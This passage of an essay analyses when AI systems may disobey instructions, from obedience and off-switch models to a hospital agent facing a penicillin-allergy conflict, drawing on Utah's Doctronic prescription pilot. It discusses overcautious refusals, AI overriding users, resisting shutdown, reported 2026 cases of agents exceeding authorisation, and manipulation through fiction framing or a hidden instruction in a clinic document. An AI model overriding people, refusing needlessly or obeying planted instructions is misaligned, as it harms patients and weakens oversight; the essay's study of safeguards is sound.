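Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In the model, a person knows her own preferences but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and chooses the action that fits them best. The researchers proved that if she is not perfectly rational, the best robot of this kind does better on average than one that always obeys. The more often she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but the longer this takes,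 because wrong orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

The proof assumes the robot has the right model of her preferences. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the coffee machine keeps track of the drink and the hour but has no concept of guests. The woman orders an espresso for a visitor, and the machine makes decaf. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm: the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

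The researchers also tested a remedy in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless, while checking whether its model could account for them. If the model often failed, it was probably missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they were not. The researchers advised that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

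### A guide that can only block

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) gives the machine less power than Milli's robot has. A leader proposes each step, and the machine, as follower, can either allow it or block it. The leader can recognise a step that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful steps from harmless ones. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful step and loses one for blocking a harmless step. If a safe route exists and both sides play optimally, the leader reaches her goal and the follower blocks only harmful steps.

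The scoring has a flaw that Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. If the handler is standing on a traffic island with fast cars on both sides, every step off it is harmful, so the robot gains a point each time it stops her, and she never gets home. A robot trained on that score could do best by leading her to the island. The handler in the game can avoid this by always choosing steps that reach the goal when they are available, but on a real street she would have to recognise those steps.

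The follower in this game also never makes a mistake, and the surroundings never change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real system might allow a harmful step.

### Three ways to be wrong

**Misjudging its own reliability.** The robot in the off-switch example might believe that the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10%. It would then calculate that acting at once is worth 9.7 and that waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth about 9.4, so it would bypass her. At the true risk, acting is worth 7 and waiting 8.45. The robot's mistake also lowers the human error rate above which it stops deferring, from 18% to about 2%. The more a robot underestimates the chance of harm, the less benefit it calculates from the correction it needs. By contrast, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but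 is too inefficient to be useful.

Even an accurate machine can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, and a guide robot detects 99% of the dangerous ones but also refuses 1% of the safe ones. In 1,000 crossings it will refuse about 11 times, and only one refusal will be justified. This may be acceptable, since a missed car could kill someone and a needless wait lasts only a few seconds. But a handler who finds that ten out of 11 refusals were groundless may start to ignore them.

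A robot in the five-step model can infer the wrong goal if its model of the human leaves out a feature, the same problem that misled Milli's robot. If it misidentifies the handler's destination, it will find conflicts that don't exist and may "correct" a route that was right. The robot can't tell whether its model is wrong or the human is mistaken, because in both cases the order doesn't fit the goal it inferred.

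Mirsky concedes that people could exploit an AI's capacity to disobey to override its safeguards. Users already get round AI models' safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction or hypothetical cases. Similarly, someone who wanted a care robot to withhold a woman's medicine could, without taking control of the robot, try to convince it that the pills were contaminated and that obeying her would harm her.

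### Mirsky's replies

One objection is that a machine cannot really disobey, because it only does what its developers programmed. Mirsky answers that the machine disobeys the user, who gave an instruction and saw it refused. That is right, and it also shows why the developers' control does not protect the user, since a refusal the developers intended can still be wrong for the user.

Another objection is that an AI teammate could turn on people, as the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Mirsky attributes HAL's behaviour to a conflict between obedience and the secrecy of its mission, and replies that a well-designed machine would put human safety first. But Mirsky also says that current systems have no clear definition of "no harm" and that outside laws and regulations have to enforce one. Designers therefore cannot build in this priority on their own, and the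 reply depends on rules that regulators would still have to write.

To guard against manipulation, Mirsky proposes a second layer of guardrails to protect the mechanism for disobedience, but doesn't specify how it would work. Mirsky also grants that an override which contradicts a person's intuition may erode their trust even when it turns out well. Mirsky therefore recommends that machines explain their overrides, and cites a study in which operators performed better when they could request information as needed than when they received explanations in a fixed sequence. An explanation on request suits a route change, but comes too late when a robot has already pulled someone off a kerb.

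### From asking to acting against an instruction

"Disobedience" covers several responses that need different amounts of justification.

| Response | What a guide robot does at the kerb | Who decides whether she crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks whether she wants this crossing or the next one | The handler |
| Warning | Tells her a car is coming, but walks on if she repeats the command | The handler |
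| Declining | Stays still, though she can let go and cross with her cane | The handler, without the robot's help |
| Blocking | Braces itself so that she cannot step off the kerb | The robot |
| Acting contrary | Pulls her back or takes her another way | The robot |

Mirsky's three premises on their own support a machine asking questions and giving warnings, because both serve the user's goal and leave the decision to the user. To justify bypassing the user, the argument must also show that telling the user would not be enough, perhaps because there is no time or because the user cannot understand the danger. The file-deletion example therefore supports a warning if the machine can pass on what it knows, and justifies bypassing the user only if it cannot.

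The checklist from Briggs and Scheutz supports a robot declining an instruction. Its questions are about whether the robot should perform an action, and a robot's lack of ability or duty to do something gives it no reason to stop a person from doing it. Hornig and Mirsky's game supports a machine blocking a person's action, but only if the machine can recognise harm and staying put is safe.

Of these results, only Milli's extends to acting against an instruction in ordinary circumstances, since the robot replaces the person's choice with its own. The result holds only while the robot's model includes what the person cares about. When the instruction is to stop, the off-switch game mostly counts against the last two responses, unless the person's judgement is as poor as a toddler's. It does not count against declining, because the person can still switch off a robot that stands still.

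Mirsky's surgical robot pauses the surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, but she may be stitching to stop the bleeding. A warning would give her the same information without interrupting her. The guide dog has more reason to act when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, because it cannot speak and she may be a step away from falling.

Many AI teammates work in software, where there is usually time to check with the user. An assistant about to delete files or send a payment can easily ask first, so it has less justification for overriding an instruction than a robot at a kerb, which may not have time to ask. Developers now write rules for when their models should question or refuse a request, and those rules can tell the model to ask before acting.

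## Applying the device rules to an AI teammate

A hospital doctor tells an AI agent to order amoxicillin for a patient with pneumonia. The agent is a language model that can read the patient's record and send orders to the pharmacy through the hospital's system. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, and the record lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor may have missed the entry, and a severe reaction can kill within minutes. Or she may know that the entry refers to a childhood rash and that the patient has taken amoxicillin safely since.

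The agent could respond in five ways.

| Response | What the agent does | If the allergy is real | If the record is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sends the order | The patient may have a severe reaction, unless a pharmacist or nurse intervenes | The patient gets the right drug on time |
| Ask | Shows the doctor the entry, and sends the order if she confirms it | The doctor can choose another drug | A short delay |
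| Hold | Keeps the order back until a second person releases it | Two people have a chance to catch the mistake | A delay until somebody responds |
| Refuse | Cancels the order and will not enter it again | The patient avoids the reaction but has no antibiotic yet | The doctor has to order the drug another way |
| Substitute | Orders a different antibiotic | The patient may do well, if the second drug suits her | The patient gets a drug that no doctor chose |

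An agent following the five-step model for guide robots would detect this conflict at the fourth step and then choose its own response. A hospital, however, has to decide beforehand which responses to permit.

### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

The closest existing permission is in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with a regulator to waive a state rule temporarily for one company. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose software renews prescriptions. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the rules that reserve renewals for licensed professionals, as long as Doctronic follows the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026). Each renewal goes through four steps.

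1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness, laboratory tests and allergies.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

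The software may renew only drugs on an agreed list, which had 191 entries according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician to review a case.

Under the signed agreement, a physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. Physicians would then review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and 5–10% of renewals each month from then on. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which is a much weaker check than the agreement requires.)

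The Office has since tightened the first threshold, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the Office must approve the move to the next phase. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%. The change is an improvement because, if most of those renewals were for blood-pressure tablets, they would reveal little about blood thinners, which are also on the list.

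The pilot began in January 2026, and the state published results from the first five months in May. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal in 72, and the reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of those. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other six or so. The software referred the remaining 28 requests to a physician, who considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

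A second physician reviewed the doubtful renewals, and the state also reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the software's recommendations. This standard is lenient because a recommendation fails only if both physicians object. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun.

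The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention an allergy, the physician would not have known either, and the physician and the software could agree on a dangerous renewal. In May, the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

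On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and objected that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement. The state replied in the Office's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. It kept the pilot running, set up a working group with the board, and removed butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) from the list of drugs.

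After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Its term ran to October 2026, and on 25 November the Office's public answers still gave that date and mentioned no extension. Anyone relying on the precedent can check whether the agreement is still in force in the state's register, *Authorized AI Pilots*.

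Utah's permission also depends on the federal government not intervening. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and Utah can waive only its own laws. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its software starts treatment. It can prescribe eight topical acne medicines. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne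 Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### What the ward agent may decide

A prescription renewal is easier to automate than the order on the ward, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The ward agent handles a new prescription for a sick patient.

The doctor still selects the treatment if the agent only asks about the allergy, but an agent that substitutes another antibiotic takes over that selection, which the bone-milling robots leave to the surgeon. The doctor may also know something that is not yet in the record, for example because a laboratory has just phoned to tell her which antibiotics will work against this infection. The agent's replacement could avoid the allergy but fail to treat the pneumonia.

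Utah sets the same limit for renewals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that August AI may not write new prescriptions, change doses or substitute drugs. Nolla's software may choose a drug, but only from a short list of creams and gels whose likely side effects are dryness and peeling. The ward agent should be able to suggest alternatives to amoxicillin, but the doctor should choose.

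### Setting operating limits by tools

The hospital could limit the agent to adults on two general wards and to a list of permitted drugs. Even this would go beyond Utah's pilots, which have excluded emergency care, acute care and unstable patients. The Office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

A general agent's limits are also harder to state than a pump's. An insulin controller can only control insulin delivery, whereas the model behind the ward agent can write letters, search the internet and run programs, and a doctor might ask it to do several of these in one conversation. A driverless car can detect that it has reached the edge of its map, but the line between "ordering drugs" and "managing the patient's treatment" is less clear.

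Engineers reply that a hospital can limit the agent's tools and permissions without restricting its tasks. The hospital would give the agent its own account, which could only read the medication and allergy lists and submit orders that carry a doctor's signed instruction. If the agent tried to replace amoxicillin with another drug, the ordering system would reject the order, whatever the agent's reasons, because the drug would not match the one in the instruction.

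This reply is largely right. It replaces an open-ended list of possible tasks with a short list of possible effects, each of which a reviewer can test. But some tools have wide effects. An agent that can edit the allergy list can delete the conflict it should report, and one that can message nurses can ask a nurse to do something its own account does not allow.

Permissions also cannot separate good uses of a tool from bad ones. An agent permitted to order amoxicillin could still order it for the wrong patient if the doctor's instruction was ambiguous and she signed the order without checking it. Tool limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but the hospital still needs evidence that the agent does its permitted work well.

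### What would count as evidence

Time in range measures most of what an insulin pump is for, but the ward agent has no equivalent single measure. The hospital would want to know how many real conflicts the agent misses, how many harmless orders it delays and for how long, how often it picks the wrong patient, and how many patients have reactions. An agent can improve on one of these measures by doing worse on another. For example, if it questioned every order, it would never miss an allergy, but it would delay every harmless order.

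The hospital could easily test the agent on allergy conflicts alone by adding known conflicts to past orders and replaying them. If the agent caught all of about 300 conflicts, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1%. But those results would be no evidence about whether it notices that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. An agent with 20 kinds of task needs 20 sets of evidence, so the hospital should grant permission for one task at a time.

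The model may also change before the hospital has finished, because an AI developer may replace a model several times a year, and the new version can respond differently to the same order. Doctronic's proposal includes using clinical outcomes to train its system further. Its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it overcautious. That may help patients, but the published agreement rates were measured before any such tuning.

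TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher, calls a related danger "scope creep". Once an organisation has adopted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny the first version received. The permission for the ward agent should therefore name the model version. A new version should repeat the replay test and start again under full supervision, unless a plan the regulator has already approved covers the change.

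### When holding an order does harm

Utah requires each tool to stop and hand the case to a person when it reaches its limits, and the Office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. The rule suits prescription renewals because most patients who ask for one still have some tablets left and can wait for a person, but a patient with a severe infection may have very little time.

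The record is also an unreliable sensor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 10% of patients report a penicillin allergy but fewer than 1% of people have one. At least nine in ten of the conflicts the agent detects could therefore be false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 orders for penicillins conflict with a recorded allergy. A hundred of the patients are really allergic, and five of those would have a severe reaction. Fifty of the 1,000 patients are in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and each hour without an antibiotic kills four in every 100 such patients.

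1. If the agent complies every time, five patients have severe reactions, most of which hospital staff can treat.
2. If it holds every order for an hour, nobody has a reaction, but two more patients die (50 × 0.04).
3. If it asks and the doctor answers in five minutes, the delay costs about 0.17 lives (2 × 5/60), or one in every 6,000 orders. She also prevents all five reactions, if she always answers correctly.

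Asking is by far the best response, but only if someone answers quickly. The agent should alert a second doctor and a pharmacist if no one answers within five minutes. The doctor must also be able to order the drug the usual way, without going through the agent, so that a hold never keeps a dying patient from getting treatment.

The agent can make the question more useful than a standard warning. Doctors override most allergy alerts from hospital software, partly because so many are false. A language model can search old notes and show the doctor that the reaction was a rash at age four and that the patient took amoxicillin last year without trouble, so the doctor can decide in seconds.

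### Who has the last word

The doctor's decision should normally stand once she has seen the entry. Even Mirsky is cautious about disobedience in medicine. In one of the paper's examples, software alerts a physician who seems to have prescribed the wrong dose but leaves the decision to the physician. Mirsky also expects designers to favour compliance in fields such as surgery, where rules are unclear and feedback is slow.

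A hold is justified when the record lists a life-threatening reaction, because a tired doctor may confirm an order without reading the warning. The agent would then wait for a pharmacist or a second doctor. This gives the agent a small power to override the doctor, and it meets most of the conditions that the fighter pilots' system met and MCAS did not. The trigger is narrow, staff know about it, and the doctor can bypass it at once. The hold still relies on the record alone, so the agent should also prompt a nurse to ask the patient or her family about the allergy.

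Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act would support this arrangement. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

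Those requirements allow a hold that the doctor can bypass, but not a refusal that nobody can overrule. Reversing an output does little good once a patient has swallowed the drug, so on the ward the doctor must be able to intervene before the pharmacy dispenses it. Article 14 does not specify when an AI system should object to an instruction.

It also does not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The later date would probably apply to the ward agent, if it counts as a medical device.

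AI developers have written their own rules on when a model may refuse. The two most detailed are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, cited here in its December 2025 version.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an instruction | The model may decline as a "conscientious objector". It should prefer raising concerns, asking or declining to more drastic action, and should object before starting a task if it can | The model follows a ranking, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. It refuses what a higher rule forbids. Otherwise it can voice a concern, but respects the user's decision |
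| Resisting correction | The model may disagree openly, but must not use deception, sabotage or escape to undermine legitimate human oversight | The model must not pursue goals of its own, such as preserving itself or evading shutdown |

The documents differ more in their reasoning than in what they would have the agent do on the ward. Anthropic gives the model more room to act on its own ethical judgement, while OpenAI relies more on the ranking of instructions. Both documents would let the agent question the order, and neither would support secretly replacing the drug. Both also sharply distinguish declining to take part from resisting the people who oversee the model.

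These statements describe intended behaviour, which training does not guarantee. In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported several cases of AI agents exceeding what their operators had authorised. An agent allowed to act against instructions has to judge for itself when an instruction or limit no longer applies, and these cases are evidence that developers cannot yet rely on that judgement. The hospital should therefore let the agent override instructions only by delaying an order, and have the ordering system enforce that limit.

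### Monitoring and liability on the ward

FDA's special controls require an insulin controller to log its commands, and the ward agent needs a fuller record. It should include the doctor's instruction, the entries the agent read, the warning it displayed, her answer, the final order and the model version. Adding the agent's explanation is useful, but it should not replace this record, because a language model can give a plausible reason that did not determine what it did.

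Utah requires Doctronic to log every decision point, and the company reports each month how many renewals its software accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed. In the acne and physiotherapy pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and the platform then returns to full physician review. This fallback is sensible because patients keep the service while the software loses its authority to act alone.

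Monitoring should also cover deliberate misuse. Outside testers found potential weaknesses to deliberate manipulation in Doctronic's system, although the state thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. On the ward, a document from another clinic might contain a hidden instruction for the agent to ignore allergies. The hospital should test the agent against such manipulation before launch and after each change of model.

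Utah leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the state's pilots require companies to carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or insure themselves. Every renewal also names a licensed physician. The Office says the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But in the agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division promises not to take action against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient.

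Those two positions are hard to reconcile. The promise is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it also means that the physician named on the prescription is less accountable than a patient might assume. Mello has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's own accountability if its errors injure patients.

On the ward, the company that supplies the agent should be responsible if the agent misses a conflict or enters an order wrongly. The hospital should be responsible for inaccurate records, excessive permissions and having too few staff to answer questions. The doctor should be responsible for confirming an order only if the agent showed her the allergy clearly and she had time to consider it.

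### The permission, written out

The resulting permission borrows most of its terms from machines that regulators already allow.

| Term | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The agent may enter drug orders that a doctor has given, for adults on two general wards, from an agreed list without controlled drugs | Narrow permission first, as with the pumps that could only suspend insulin |
| If an order conflicts with a recorded allergy, the agent shows the doctor the entry and waits. If the recorded reaction was life-threatening, it holds the order until a pharmacist or second doctor releases it | Stopping before acting, as in Utah's rule on handing over cases |
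| After five minutes without an answer, it alerts a second doctor and a pharmacist. The first doctor can order the drug herself at any time | A fallback that does not depend on the failed part, as when a pump loses its sensor |
| The ordering system logs every instruction, warning, answer and order | The insulin controller's event log |
| At first the doctor confirms the details of every order. After 300 orders in a drug group without a serious error, the agent may send orders in that group without this check if there is no conflict | Staged widening, as in Utah's separate thresholds for groups of medicines |
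| A new model version returns to the first stage until it passes the same tests | Approval of changes to a cleared device |
| One named company answers for the agent's errors, reports severe harm within 24 hours and carries insurance. The hospital can withdraw the permission at any time | Britain's responsible company for each self-driving car, and Utah's power to end an agreement |

The agent may never:

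- substitute a drug, or change its dose, route or timing
- edit or delete an allergy entry
- conceal a hold, or mark an order as sent when it has not sent it
- use another person's account, or a tool that the hospital has not granted
- ask a member of staff or another AI system to do what it may not do itself
- continue after an authorised person tells it to stop, or interfere with its own shutdown, log or replacement.

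The ordering system can enforce the first two prohibitions by rejecting any order that differs from the doctor's instruction and by not letting the agent edit allergy records. It cannot detect when the agent has persuaded a nurse to give a drug. Until the hospital has tested whether the agent does this, the agent should be able to message only the doctor who gave the order and the people who can release a hold.
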